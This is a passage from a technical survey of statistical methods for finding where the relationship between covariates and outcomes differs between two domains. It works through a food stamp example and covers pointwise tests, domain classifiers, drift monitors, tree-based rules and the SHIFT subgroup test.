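A *simultaneous band* fixes this by using a larger critical value, chosen so that the band contains the true gap at all scores at once in 95% of samples. For the gap between two lines, that value is √(2F), where F is the 95th percentile of the F distribution with 2 and 96 degrees of freedom. The 2 is the number of unknowns in the gap, an intercept and a slope. Potthoff drew on work on simultaneous intervals by Henry Scheffé and by Roy and Bose. In the example, the critical value rises to 2.49, and the region shrinks to scores above 6.65. The other solution is −1.97, which is not a possible score, so the apparent gain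 for the least needy households disappears. Their gap at a score of 0 was $50 with a standard error of $22, or 2.24 standard errors, which is enough to pass the pointwise test but less than the 2.49 the simultaneous test requires.

The lines also extend beyond the data. Long's widely used R implementation reports the observed range separately, because any region outside it is extrapolation. With two domains, the relevant range is where their data overlap.

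A simultaneous band gives no protection if the relationship isn't a straight line. Suppose the target state pays $60 less to every household with a score above 7 and the same to everyone else, and the households are spread evenly over the scores. The difference between the best-fitting lines is then about +$20 at a score of 0 and −$56 at a score of 10. Fitting straight lines spreads the local change over the whole range of scores, so with enough data the method would indicate, with high confidence, that the least needy households gained, although nothing changed for them.

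The obvious remedy is to replace the lines with more flexible models. Stępka and Stefanowski (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, compare a model's predictions before and after retraining on recent data, and average the absolute difference around the centres of groups of similar cases. On synthetic data in which one cluster of cases vanished and nothing else changed, the disagreement was approximately zero, as it should be when only the covariates shift. But such a map has no standard error, and two flexible models trained on different samples disagree somewhat even if the relationship is the same, probably most where one domain has few cases.

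### Comparing whole distributions at a point

A map of the regression gap also misses changes that leave the mean alone. Yan, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing*, compare the whole distributions instead, and give a significance test at any chosen x. Their measure is the *conditional energy distance*:

D(x) = 2E|Y_P − Y_Q| − E|Y_P − Y_P′| − E|Y_Q − Y_Q′|

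For cases with covariates x, Y_P and Y_P′ are two independent source outcomes, and Y_Q and Y_Q′ are two independent target outcomes. The formula compares the distance between outcomes from different domains with the distance between outcomes from the same domain. D(x) is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

For a yes-or-no outcome, D(x) is twice the squared difference between the rates, which gives 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 in cell 4 and zero in the other cells. In the income example, where only the spread differs, D(x) is about $4,700 if incomes are normally distributed.

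Yan and colleagues prove that this distance equals a squared maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel measure from the overall tests, computed at a single x. They mostly use the kernel form, which allows outcomes that are curves or images. With the simplest kernel, the product of the two outcomes, this form reduces to the size of the regression gap.

With continuous covariates no case has exactly the value x, so the estimate uses cases nearby. Each case gets a weight w that falls with its distance from x, at a rate set by a bandwidth h. The estimate of E|Y_P − Y_P′|, for example, is a weighted average over pairs of source cases:

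Σ wᵢwⱼ|Yᵢ − Yⱼ| / Σ wᵢwⱼ, summed over i ≠ j.

To find out how large the estimate would be if nothing had changed at x, one needs its distribution under the null hypothesis, which depends on infinitely many unknown quantities. Yan and colleagues therefore simulate it with a *local bootstrap*:

1. Keep every case's covariates and domain, and throw away its outcome.
2. Draw it a new outcome from the cases near it in both domains together, with closer cases more likely to supply it.
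3. Recompute the distance at x, and repeat the whole procedure B times.

The new data have the same covariate shift as the old, but the outcome no longer depends on the domain. The p-value is one plus the number of simulated distances above the real one, divided by B + 1.

In a simulation with one covariate and 150 cases per domain, the mean outcome followed a wave in the source and its mirror image in the target, so the two means were equal only where the covariate was a whole number. At −1, 0 and 1, the test rejected equality in 4.6% to 5.5% of samples, close to the intended 5%. Its power rose with the gap between the waves but fell towards the edges of the covariate's range, where there were fewer cases.

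A second simulation had two covariates, 300 cases per domain and a relationship that changed in two opposite quadrants of a square. On a grid of 400 points, the test rejected at most points in the changed quadrants and at none in the other two. This was a single dataset, and the clean result was partly luck. If nothing had changed anywhere, 400 tests at the 5% level would produce 20 false rejections on average. Neighbouring points share most of their cases, so false rejections would cluster and look just like a region where the relationship had changed. The method has no counterpart to the simultaneous band.

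Yan and colleagues analyse real data from 88 runs of an experimental engine. The outcome is the concentration of nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, and the covariate is the equivalence ratio, a measure of the fuel-air mixture. The two domains are 39 runs at low compression and 49 at high compression. An overall test gave a p-value of 0.020. Tests at ratios from 0.75 to 1.15 gave p-values below 0.05 only between 0.75 and 0.83. This agrees with the scatter plot, where the low-compression runs emit less at small ratios and the groups overlap at large ones. The upper border of 0.83 is pointwise, so it calls for the same caution as the 5.93 in the food aid example.

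### Smoothing bias and the number of covariates

Using neighbours brings back the problem of mixed cells. Suppose we want the distance at a need score of 3. The source has more households just above 3, and the target has more just below. If aid rises with need, the source households in the window receive more aid on average than the target households, even if the two states treat every score identically. With ordinary weights, the resulting bias shrinks with the square of the bandwidth.

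Yan and colleagues make the bias negligible relative to the noise by *undersmoothing*, which means choosing a narrower window than the one that would estimate the distance most accurately. At a single x, this works with ordinary weights for any number of covariates.

The overall version of the test integrates the squared discrepancy over all x, with weight {f_P(x) f_Q(x)}², where f_P and f_Q are the densities of the covariates in the two domains. This weight avoids dividing by densities close to zero, but it also gives rare cases very little influence. In the food stamp example, cell 4 would get one sixteenth of the weight of cell 1. Averaging over x reduces the noise, so the bias has to be smaller than in the pointwise test. With four or more covariates, no bandwidth makes the bias small enough with ordinary kernels. The test then needs *higher-order kernels*, which give slightly negative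 weights to cases at some distance from x so that the leading part of the bias cancels.

With such a kernel and four covariates, the overall test falsely rejected in just under 2% of simulated samples and had more power than Hu and Lei's rank test. Hu and Lei's test had more power in a simpler setting with one covariate and linear relationships. The kernel test tends to be conservative. In one scenario where the noise varied with the covariate, it falsely rejected in only 0.3% of samples with 200 observations per domain, so it probably loses some power.

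Whichever kernel is used, a window of a given width contains fewer neighbours as the number of covariates grows. If 1,000 cases are spread evenly over the covariates, a window that covers a fifth of each covariate's range contains 200 cases with one covariate, 40 with two, and between one and two with four. Yan and colleagues suggest that random forests or neural networks might do better than kernel smoothing when there are many covariates, but the distribution of the resulting test statistic would be hard to derive.

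The estimate combines two cases from each domain at a time, so a naive program would need time proportional to the fourth power of the sample size. Yan and colleagues rearrange the sums so that the time grows only with the square. A map still takes many evaluations, such as 120,000 for 400 points with 299 bootstrap rounds each.

### Two domain classifiers

Another way to map the difference is to train two classifiers to predict the domain, one from X alone and the other from X and Y. If the relationship is the same in both domains at x, the two predictions agree there.

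The table shows the correct probabilities that a household comes from the target, when the two states supply equal numbers of households.

| Cell | From X alone | From X, with Y = 1 | From X, with Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 0.286 | 0.200 | 0.500 |

The covariate shift makes the first column differ from one half in every cell. The outcome changes the prediction only in cell 4. A household there that receives food stamps is more likely to come from the source, where the rate of receipt is 0.8, than we would predict from its need alone.

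The size of the movement is informative too. If we turn the probabilities into odds, Bayes' rule gives

odds(x, y) / odds(x) = Q(y | x) / P(y | x).

In cell 4, the odds for recipients fall from 0.4 to 0.25, a factor of 0.625, which equals 0.5/0.8. The odds for non-recipients rise from 0.4 to 1, a factor of 2.5, which equals 0.5/0.2. The classifiers therefore recover how the outcome's distribution changed without estimates of the rates themselves. They also handle many covariates more easily than kernel weights do, because any classification method can be used.

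To get one number per x, we can measure how much the classifier's expected log loss drops when the outcome is added to its inputs. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true domain. The drop is 0.043 in cell 4 and zero elsewhere, and it averages 0.0075 over all the households. Using X alone, compared with no inputs, reduces the loss by 0.028, so most of the difference between the two states is covariate shift.

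*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) builds a monitor on these two averages. The monitor compares a reference window of past cases with a sliding window of recent ones. It reports a conditional shift if the drop from adding Y is large enough, or a covariate shift if only the drop from X is. The two drops together cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, which is the loss of a classifier that guesses. When X alone nearly identifies the window, adding Y can barely reduce the loss further, even if the relationship changed. The monitor therefore reports a third result, *incomparable*, when the drop from X exceeds 90% of ln 2. This is the common-support problem again, which most detectors have no way to report.

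Oda tested the monitor on simulated streams of 20,000 cases, with any change occurring halfway through. The relationship changed in two kinds of stream, only the covariates changed in a third, and nothing changed in a fourth. Each kind had ten runs. The monitor raised no false alarms, detected every change and identified its type correctly, with a delay of 500 to 1,650 cases. With only 40 runs, these results are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. A detector that used only the inputs missed every change in the relationship. Detectors that track a model's errors usually raised alarms for the covariate shift too, which would have led an operator who retrained at every alarm to do so unnecessarily.

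On the covariate stream, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. On one of the streams where the rule changed, it raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. The monitor led to retraining only in the second case. But it depends on labels arriving promptly. When Oda delayed them by 1,000 cases, it detected conditional shifts 1,000 cases later.

A competing method, WATCH, reacted much faster to a sharp change, within 34 to 51 cases, but missed three of five subtler ones in Oda's reimplementation. For changes close to the monitor's threshold, repeated testing gave a definite answer in 63% of runs, split almost evenly between the two types. A version that accumulates evidence over time postpones the decision in such cases.

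Oda's monitor reports the type of a change but not where it occurs, because it averages over X. It already has everything needed for a map, but a map is easier to get wrong than an average, and the most dangerous mistake is a poor classifier for X alone. Suppose nothing changed in cell 4, and the first classifier ignores need and gives every household a probability of 0.5. Recipients are needier, and needy households are more common in the source, so the second classifier gives recipients 0.444 and non-recipients 0.545. The outcome seems to help only because it carries information about need that the first classifier ignored. A poor second classifier instead hides real changes. Oda finds the same asymmetry in the monitor, where only the first classifier's excess error can inflate an alarm.

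Accuracy is also an insensitive way to compare the two classifiers when one outcome is rare. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) used card-fraud data to make this comparison between an early training period and each of four later windows of 59,054 transactions. In every window, more than half of the 376 features had shifted. The classifiers identified the period with 68% to 70% accuracy whether or not they were given the fraud labels, and the adjusted p-value was 0.806 in all four windows. Ozechi concludes that the relationship between the features and fraud was stable. A separate fraud classifier also did not get significantly worse.

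But only 3% to 4% of the transactions were fraudulent. Even if the label had let the classifier assign every fraudulent transaction to the right period, overall accuracy would have risen by little more than one percentage point, so a large change confined to one type of fraud could easily go unnoticed. Comparing the two predictions among the fraudulent transactions alone would be a more sensitive check.

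### Drift localisation

A neighbouring field studies data that arrive over time, and calls the search for affected cases *drift localisation*. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, define the affected set as

L = {x : P(T | X = x) ≠ P(T)},

where T is the time window that a case came from. With two windows, this is the set of values where the mix of domains differs from the overall mix. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2019), a forerunner of Yan and colleagues' local test, likewise turned the comparison of two distributions into a regression problem. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* was a response to overall tests that conceal where the difference lies.

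Most localisation methods form groups of similar cases and compare the mix of domains in each group with the overall mix. A *kdq-tree* forms groups by cutting the space into boxes along the coordinate axes, without using the domains. LDD-DIS uses the nearest neighbours of each case. A model-based method trains a decision tree to predict the domain, so that the mixes in its groups differ as much as possible. (Such trees can also give readable rules; see the next section.) The first two methods can waste cases on badly chosen groups. The tree's groups are better, but it overfits, so one has to test them on cases not used to train it, which leaves only a few cases in each group.

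Hinder and colleagues avoid groups with *conformal prediction*, which turns a classifier's scores into p-values by ranking them among the scores of held-out cases. They train a domain classifier on a bootstrap sample and use the cases left out of it for the ranking. For a case x and a domain c, the p-value is

p_c(x) = (1 + the number of left-out cases from c that score no higher than x) / (1 + the number of left-out cases from c),

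where the score is the classifier's probability for domain c. If p_c(x) is small, x would be an unusual case for domain c. The method takes the smaller of the two domains' p-values, repeats this over many bootstrap samples and reports the median. Since the held-out cases only have to calibrate a single score, fewer of them are enough, and more remain for training.

The experiments used three image datasets. For Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and NINCO (photographs), each run had 60 images per window. Only 10 of the 120 were affected, because one class of object appeared only before the change and another only after it. The third dataset had photographs of ten kinds of things, and the only difference between windows was the direction in which a fish, the tench, faced. No method did better than chance on this subtler change with small samples, so Hinder and colleagues used 250 images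 per window, with 98 of the 500 affected.

They scored the methods by how reliably affected images got lower p-values than unaffected ones over 500 runs. The conformal method with a small neural network was best on the first two datasets. On the fish images, the conformal method was best with decision trees, while its neural network version did worse than the older tree-based method. With thousands of bootstrap samples, the version with trees ranked a random affected fish image ahead of a random unaffected one about 90% of the time. The conformal approach therefore helps, but the best classifier to use with it varies by dataset, and an analyst would not have the affected and unaffected labels needed to identify it.

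A good ranking also doesn't guarantee usable p-values. An ordinary bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the cases, or about 22 of the 60 images in each window. The smallest possible p-value is then about 1/23, or 0.043, so no single image can be identified as affected at the 1% level.

A more basic drawback is that L can include points where the *relationship* did not change. The images had no separate outcome, so the methods found changes in X. In the food stamp example, all four cells belong to L, because the covariate shift alone moves their shares of target households away from one half. Cell 4 has the largest departure, but its share would be the same if its food stamp rate had never changed. Adding Y to the recorded data doesn't solve this by itself. L then contains every combination of cell and outcome except households in cell 4 that do not receive food stamps. Their share is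 exactly one half, because the covariate shift and the conditional shift cancel.

To find conditional shift, a localisation method has to treat Y separately from X. It can compare the mix of source and target households given X and Y with the mix given X alone, as the two classifiers do, or it can first reweight the target households, as the density-ratio tests do. After reweighting, only the two groups in cell 4 stand out, with a target share of 0.385 among recipients and 0.714 among non-recipients.

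## How does a decision tree turn the difference into a readable rule?

A pointwise map gives a number for every combination of covariate values. An analyst can plot it for one or two covariates, but not for the nine in the census income data that Liu and colleagues studied. A decision tree reduces the map to a few rules. It divides the cases with yes-or-no questions about single covariates, such as whether a person works more than 35 hours a week, and gives every case in a final group, or *leaf*, the same value. The answers that lead to a leaf form a readable rule.

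### From two domains to one rule

Liu and colleagues find a region of conditional shift in four steps:

1. Train a domain classifier. Let π(x) be its probability that a case with covariates x comes from the target.
2. Use π(x) to weight the cases so that the covariates have the same distribution in both domains.
3. Fit one outcome model to the weighted source cases and another to the weighted target cases. Call their predictions m̂_P(x) and m̂_Q(x).
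4. Pool the weighted cases, fit a shallow tree h(x) to |m̂_P(x) − m̂_Q(x)|, and report the leaves where h(x) is at least a threshold b.

The common distribution in step 2 is the *shared distribution*, which comes from Cai and colleagues. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the covariates in the source and the target, its density is

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is large only where both densities are large. We reach it by weighting each source case in proportion to q/(p + q) and each target case in proportion to p/(p + q). When the two domains supply equal numbers of cases, these weights are π(x) and 1 − π(x). In general, we divide π(x) and 1 − π(x) by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)), where α is the target's share of the pooled cases.

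The density-ratio tests moved one domain all the way to the other, and a few target cases with huge weights could dominate the result. Here both domains move towards a compromise, and neither q/(p + q) nor p/(p + q) can exceed 1. In the food stamp example, with equal numbers of households from each state, the steps give:

| Cell | Weight, source case | Weight, target case | Share of shared distribution | Source model | Target model | Absolute difference |
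|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.385 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.29 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The weights matter most when the outcome models are too simple. Suppose each model can predict only a single rate for cells 1 to 3. Without weights, the two predictions would differ (0.40 and 0.36, as earlier) only because the domains have different mixes of households. With weights, both are 0.379. If the relationship is the same in both domains, the two weighted fits converge to the same function, even if that function describes the outcome badly.

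Cai and colleagues also consider other shared distributions, and report that their conclusions are not very sensitive to the choice. One is proportional to the smaller of p and q, which would give cell 4 a share of 0.125. Another keeps p + q wherever the smaller density is at least a fraction ε of the larger, and drops everything else. They find this one intuitive but object that ε is arbitrary. In the food stamp example, the smaller density in cell 4 is 0.4 times the larger, so an ε of 0.5 would remove the only cell where anything changed.

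In the last step, the tree-fitting procedure tries every cut and keeps the one that leaves the least variance within the two groups. Since the total variance is fixed, this cut also best separates the groups' average differences. In the example, the total variance is 0.0115. Separating cell 4 from the rest removes all of it, while a cut between cells 2 and 3 removes 0.0033 and one between cells 1 and 2 removes 0.0010. So the tree splits households by whether their need is at level 4. Its two leaves have values of 0 and 0.3, and with b = 0.1 the reported region is "need = 4".

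If a minimum leaf size had forced cells 3 and 4 into one leaf, that leaf's value would have been 0.12. Applying the same threshold would then have flagged both cells, even though the rule is unchanged for most households in the leaf.

Taking absolute differences keeps opposite changes from cancelling. In the earlier variation where the rate rises by 0.15 in cell 3 and falls by 0.3 in cell 4, a leaf with both cells has an average absolute difference of 0.21 but an average signed difference of only −0.03. However, the rule no longer shows whether the rate rose or fell.

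Because the tree makes one cut at a time, it can also miss regions that need two cuts, such as the opposite quadrants in Yan and colleagues' simulation. If the cases are spread evenly, the relationship changes for half the cases on each side of any single cut, so no first cut looks better than another. The tree would find the quadrants only if its first cut happened to fall near the middle.

### The rules for California and Puerto Rico

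Liu and colleagues tried the method on predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, with 20,000 people from California as the source and 4,000 from Puerto Rico as the target. They obtained one region with XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and another with a neural network.

| Condition | Rule with XGBoost | Rule with the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Education | College or more | College or more |
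| Weekly working hours | 34.5 to 49.5 | More than 35.5 |
| Sex | Female | Female |
| Age | 31 or over | 39 or over |
| Occupation | Management, business, finance, law, education or entertainment | Any |

Both rules describe women with a college education who work roughly full time. They differ on age and occupation, and only XGBoost's has an upper limit on hours. A 45-year-old nurse with a degree who works 40 hours a week meets only the neural network's rule, while a 35-year-old teacher with the same education and hours meets only XGBoost's. Liu and colleagues summarise the finding as a large difference among college-educated people in business and educational roles. That summary omits sex, which is in both rules, and includes occupation, which is in only one.

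How seriously two rules disagree depends on how many people meet one but not the other, which we can't tell from the wording. When two covariates are closely related, two trees can split on different ones and still pick out nearly the same people. An analyst comparing rules should therefore count the cases that meet both.

The rules also depend on measuring the change as a difference in probability. In the data, 41% of the Californians earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% of the Puerto Ricans. Suppose the odds of earning that much were one-fifth as high in Puerto Rico for every kind of person. In a group where 60% of Californians earn that much, 23% of Puerto Ricans would, a gap of 37 points. In a group where 5% of Californians do, the gap would be only four points. A tree would report educated people with full-time jobs, even though the odds changed by the same factor for everyone.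 This may not be what happened in Puerto Rico, and the rule did help identify the missing language variable, but the rule may partly describe which Californians earn well.

### What the tree reports when nothing changed

The absolute difference between two fitted models is almost never zero, even when the regression gap is zero everywhere. Suppose a leaf contains 25 labelled households from each state, and the true rate is 0.5 in both. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/25) = 0.14, so its absolute value averages about 0.11. With a threshold of b = 0.1, the tree would report such a leaf about half the time. If the tree has eight such leaves, the largest difference averages 0.25, not much less than the real change in cell 4.

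Collecting more source data helps only a little. With unlimited source households and 25 from the target, the average would still be 0.08.

Larger leaves do not solve the problem either, because the tree averages absolute differences. Suppose a leaf contains ten small cells, each with 25 households from each state and a separate estimate for each state, and nothing changed in any of them. Their absolute differences average 0.11, the same as for a single cell. If we pooled the households before comparing the two rates, the expected absolute difference would be only 0.036. Outcome models that share information across cells reduce the noise, but flexible ones may not reduce it enough. Liu and colleagues found that XGBoost and a similar method, LightGBM, easily overfit the target model when target data were scarce, so they used a random forest instead.

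They also suggest a variant that needs no target model and fits the tree to |Y − m̂_P(X)|, the source model's error on the target cases. With a yes-or-no outcome, however, this error is large wherever the outcome is hard to predict. In the food stamp example, its expected values in cells 1 to 4 are 0.32, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.50. The best first cut separates cell 1 from the other three, which does not show where the rule changed. Subtracting the same model's error in the source, which is 0.32, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.32, would correct this by leaving a difference only in cell 4.

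The algorithm gives no p-value for its region, and getting a valid one requires further steps, such as testing the leaf on held-out cases. The analyst must also choose the threshold and the depth of the tree. Liu and colleagues call their case study "a (heuristic) vignette" meant to show the need for better methods, and the revised version of their paper, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), still presents its case studies as illustrations. The Puerto Rico rules seem best read that way too. The loss of accuracy there was large and mostly due to conditional shift, so the rules probably reflect a real change in the relationship between outcome and covariates, but there is much less reason to trust the exact cutoffs, such as 31 years or 49.5 hours.

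### Growing the tree on the outcomes

One way to avoid averaging absolute values is to grow the tree on the outcomes themselves. Researchers use *causal trees* to find patients for whom a treatment works unusually well or badly. A causal tree chooses cuts that make the difference in mean outcome between treated and untreated people vary as much as possible from leaf to leaf. If we replace the treatment with the domain, the leaves show where the regression gap is large. Each leaf has a signed difference, which shows the direction of the gap, and the noise in that difference shrinks as the leaf contains more data. But real changes in opposite directions can again cancel within a leaf.

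Source and target cases in the same leaf differ on average, unlike treated and untreated patients in a randomised trial. The tree therefore needs an outcome model or weights, such as those for the shared distribution, to adjust for covariates inside each leaf.

Lim, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance*, take up a related problem with many domains at once. They look for the kinds of case on which doctors or judges decide differently, so each decision-maker plays the part of a domain and the decision is the outcome. Some of their data have fewer than nine cases per doctor, far too few to fit a model for each. Their method works as follows:

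1. Fit one model of the decision for everybody, and compute each case's residual, the actual decision minus the predicted one.
2. Starting with all cases as the region, put the decision-makers whose residuals in the region average zero or more into a group G.
3. Fit a tree, or another model, to the residuals, with zeros for the cases of decision-makers outside G.
4. Make the region the share β of cases with the highest predictions, and repeat from step 2 until it stops changing.

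This procedure tries to maximise the average covariance between the decision and membership of G, given X. With only two domains and the source as the group, the covariance at x is π(x)(1 − π(x)) times the amount by which the source's mean outcome exceeds the target's. In cell 4 that is 0.286 × 0.714 × 0.3 = 0.061, and elsewhere it is zero. Multiplying π(1 − π) by the density of the pooled cases gives pq/(p + q), up to a constant, as in the shared distribution. So both methods give the least influence to covariate values that are rare in either domain.

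Lim and colleagues tested their method on artificial decision-makers who differed only on drug possession charges, or only on misdemeanours by people aged 35 or under. It recovered these regions well even with 87 decision-makers, while methods that include each decision-maker in the model performed worse as the number of decision-makers grew. This advantage is smaller for an analyst with just two domains.

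They also analysed the first treatment that 3,576 patients with type 2 diabetes received from 176 group practices. A decision tree found disagreement over the treatment of two groups: patients with an eGFR, a measure of kidney function, below 71.5, and patients with an eGFR above 98.5 and creatinine above 0.815. Metformin is the usual first choice, but doctors traditionally avoid it when kidney function is poor, so disagreement over the first group makes sense. Disagreement over the second group has no obvious medical explanation, which makes it a more interesting lead.

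The measure of disagreement in the region was 0.103 on the training data and 0.092 on held-out patients. Random groups of the same size averaged 0.051, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Their average is well above zero because the measure counts only positive deviations, so noise inflates it, as it does the absolute differences above. Comparing the region with random groups allows for this, and the region's disagreement is still clearly higher. This check would be easy to add to Liu and colleagues' algorithm.

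To choose β, Lim and colleagues shuffle the decision-makers among the cases, rerun the search, and pick the β whose original result is most unusual compared with the shuffled results. Shuffling also gives all decision-makers the same mix of cases. If the domains were two states with different covariates, shuffling would remove the covariate shift along with the conditional shift, so the shuffled results would not include errors caused by the covariate shift. The local bootstrap for pointwise maps avoids this by keeping every case's covariates and domain fixed.

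### Rules for where two models disagree

If we have one model trained on the source and another on the target, we can look for rules that describe where their predictions differ. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) does this for classifiers, using only unlabelled cases. The direct approach marks each case "same" or "different", depending on whether the two models' predictions agree, and fits a tree to those labels. Another approach trains a *surrogate* for each model, a simple tree that imitates its predictions, and finds the combinations of leaves where the two trees disagree. This tends to produce a very long list of combinations, because the two trees split the covariate space in different places.

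Their *joint surrogate tree* makes the two models' surrogate trees share their first questions. The trees separate only where one more question would perfectly reproduce at least one model's predictions for the cases that reach that point. A rule consists of the shared questions followed by the separate ones that lead to opposite predictions, so the reader can see where the models' decision processes begin to differ.

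On 13 datasets with two pairs of models each, separate surrogates gave 337 rules on average and the joint tree gave 21. The joint tree's rules were almost as precise, in that nearly as large a share of the cases they covered were real disagreements, but they covered about a quarter fewer of the disagreements. A short list of rules can leave out most of the difference. On one credit dataset, the two most similar models disagreed on 17% of cases. The joint tree's rules covered only 6% of these disagreements, and three quarters of the cases they covered were ones where the models agreed.

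Haldar and colleagues also compared the joint tree with the direct tree and with *rule sets*, which are unordered lists of conditions. On nine datasets the joint tree needed 16 rules on average, the direct tree 10.5 and the rule sets 38. The joint tree had the best average accuracy, but its advantage over the other two was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The direct tree is therefore still a reasonable choice for someone who only wants to know where the models differ.

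These rules compare yes-or-no predictions, which is the main problem for our purposes. If the food stamp rate in cell 4 had fallen to 0.49, the two states' best classifiers would disagree there, but at 0.51 they would agree and the method would report nothing, even though the rate had fallen by almost 30 points in both cases. Conversely, in a cell where the rate is 0.5 in both states, two models trained on different samples will often make different predictions by chance.

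Rules are also unstable. Haldar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a slight change at the root of a tree can produce a very different tree, because every later question depends on the first. One response is to look at many good trees instead of one. The software package *Rashomon Set of Optimal Trees* (ROOT) collects trees that perform nearly as well as the best and summarises their stable patterns in a single tree. A condition that appears in nearly all of them deserves more trust than one that appears in a few. But the trees all use the same data, so a chance difference in the data can appear in every tree.

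### Rules that describe covariate shift

A rule about a difference between domains may not concern the outcome. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fixed model's average prediction changes between two datasets, P and Q. For each question in a decision tree, it records the share of cases reaching that question for which the answer is yes, in P and in Q. It then divides the change in the average prediction among these shares using *Shapley values*, which average the effect of changing one share over every order in which the shares could change.

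Suppose the model predicts the source rate in each cell, and its tree first separates cells 1 and 2 from cells 3 and 4. The model's average prediction falls from 0.50 in the source to 0.40 in the target. The share of households in cells 3 and 4 drops from 0.5 to 0.3, which accounts for 0.078 of the fall. Changes in the mix within each pair of cells account for the remaining 0.022.

These numbers would be the same if the food stamp rate in cell 4 had never changed, since the method uses no outcomes. The explanation is always complete for a single tree. For other models, an average of less than 6% of the change remained unexplained across 250 shifts between states and years in census data. The method is therefore a good guide to the covariate shift, including the order problem from the worked example at the beginning. But the same rule, such as "college degree and more than 35 hours", can mean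 that such people became rarer if it comes from Bewley and colleagues, or that their chance of a high income changed if it comes from Liu and colleagues.

### Cases that occur in only one domain

The shared distribution gives no weight to covariate values that one domain lacks. The domain classifier would identify the households in the earlier fifth cell, whose housing programme existed only in the target, so they would have zero weight and no influence on the tree. But if the tree cuts at "need of at least 4" and these households are very needy, the finished rule would still cover them, although nobody has compared them with anyone in the source.

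An analyst can guard against this by fitting another tree to π(x) and marking the leaves where it is close to 0 or 1, which gives a readable description of where the comparison is impossible. *Package 'ROOT'*, the manual for ROOT, describes a similar tree for researchers who want to apply a medical trial's results to a wider population. Its leaves are marked as represented, to keep, or under-represented, to drop. Limited overlap between the trial and that population is part of what makes a group under-represented. Reporting such a tree next to the one for conditional shift would distinguish groups where no change was found from groups where no comparison was possible.

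Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, try to extend the comparison to these cases. With no source rate to subtract there, an average of the conditional shift over the target has no definite value. Instead of comparing outcomes at the same x, they compare pairs of nearby points. *Optimal transport* provides the pairs by finding the way to turn the source's covariate distribution into the target's that moves cases the least distance in total. A small added penalty (the entropic part of their method) spreads the pairs out and makes the solution unique. The measure is

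E[W(P(Y | X = x_P), Q(Y | X = x_Q))],

averaged over the pairs (x_P, x_Q). W is the Wasserstein distance between the two outcome distributions, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the absolute difference in rates.

This lets us compare the fifth cell with the most similar source households. It requires a meaningful distance between households and assumes that nearby households should have similar outcomes. Even without a fifth cell, the measure mixes the two kinds of shift. In the four-cell example, if we count the distance between neighbouring cells as 1 and make the penalty negligible, the measure is 0.13. If the rate in cell 4 had stayed at 0.8, the measure would still be 0.10, because the target has fewer needy households, so some source households are paired with target households in a lower cell with a lower rate.

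Chen and Xia designed the measure to bound a model's error in the target, which doesn't require it to be zero when the relationship is unchanged. It is also a single average, so it does not identify a region. A tree fitted to the differences between paired points would pick out places where the outcome varies steeply with the covariates as well as places where the relationship changed.

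## How can one tell which groups a model now fails because the relationship changed?

A tree fitted to the difference between two models gives a readable region but no p-value, and the region may include changes that don't worsen the performance of the model in use. An agency that already relies on a model may have a narrower question: whether the model has become much worse for some sizeable group of households because the relationship between attributes and food stamps changed. Singh and colleagues developed a test for this called SHIFT (Subgroup-scanning Hierarchical Inference Framework for performance drifT). Their free software needs only the model's outputs, not its internals.

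The average loss in a group A can rise because the model does worse on the same kinds of case, or because the group now contains more of the cases that were always hard to predict. SHIFT separates the two:

outcome part = E_Q[R_Q(X) − R_P(X) | X in A]

covariate part = E_Q[R_P(X) | X in A] − E_P[R_P(X) | X in A]

The outcome part and the covariate part add up to the whole change in the group's average loss. One example is the model that predicts food stamps wherever the source rate is above one half. In the source, it errs on 20%, 40%, 40% and 20% of households in cells 1 to 4. In the target, its error in cell 4 rises to 50%. For cells 3 and 4 together, the error rises from 0.30 to 0.43. The outcome part is 0.10, because cell 4 makes up a third of this group in the target and its loss gap is 0.3. The covariate part is 0.03, because cell 3, which was already harder to predict in the source,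 grew from half of the group to two thirds.

The null hypothesis is that the outcome part is at most a tolerance τ in every group that makes up more than a share ε of both domains. The analyst chooses τ and ε before looking at the data. SHIFT has a parallel test for the covariate part.

### Choosing a group to test

With continuous covariates there are infinitely many groups. SHIFT tests only one, the group that seems most likely to violate the null hypothesis. The outcome part of a group is above τ exactly when

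E_Q[(R_Q(X) − R_P(X) − τ) · 1{X in A}] > 0,

where 1{X in A} is 1 for cases in the group and 0 for all others. Each covariate value in the group therefore adds its loss gap minus τ, multiplied by how common it is in the target. Values with a gap above τ increase the total and values with a smaller gap reduce it. The total is largest for the group that contains all of the former and none of the latter:

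A* = {x : R_Q(x) − R_P(x) > τ}.

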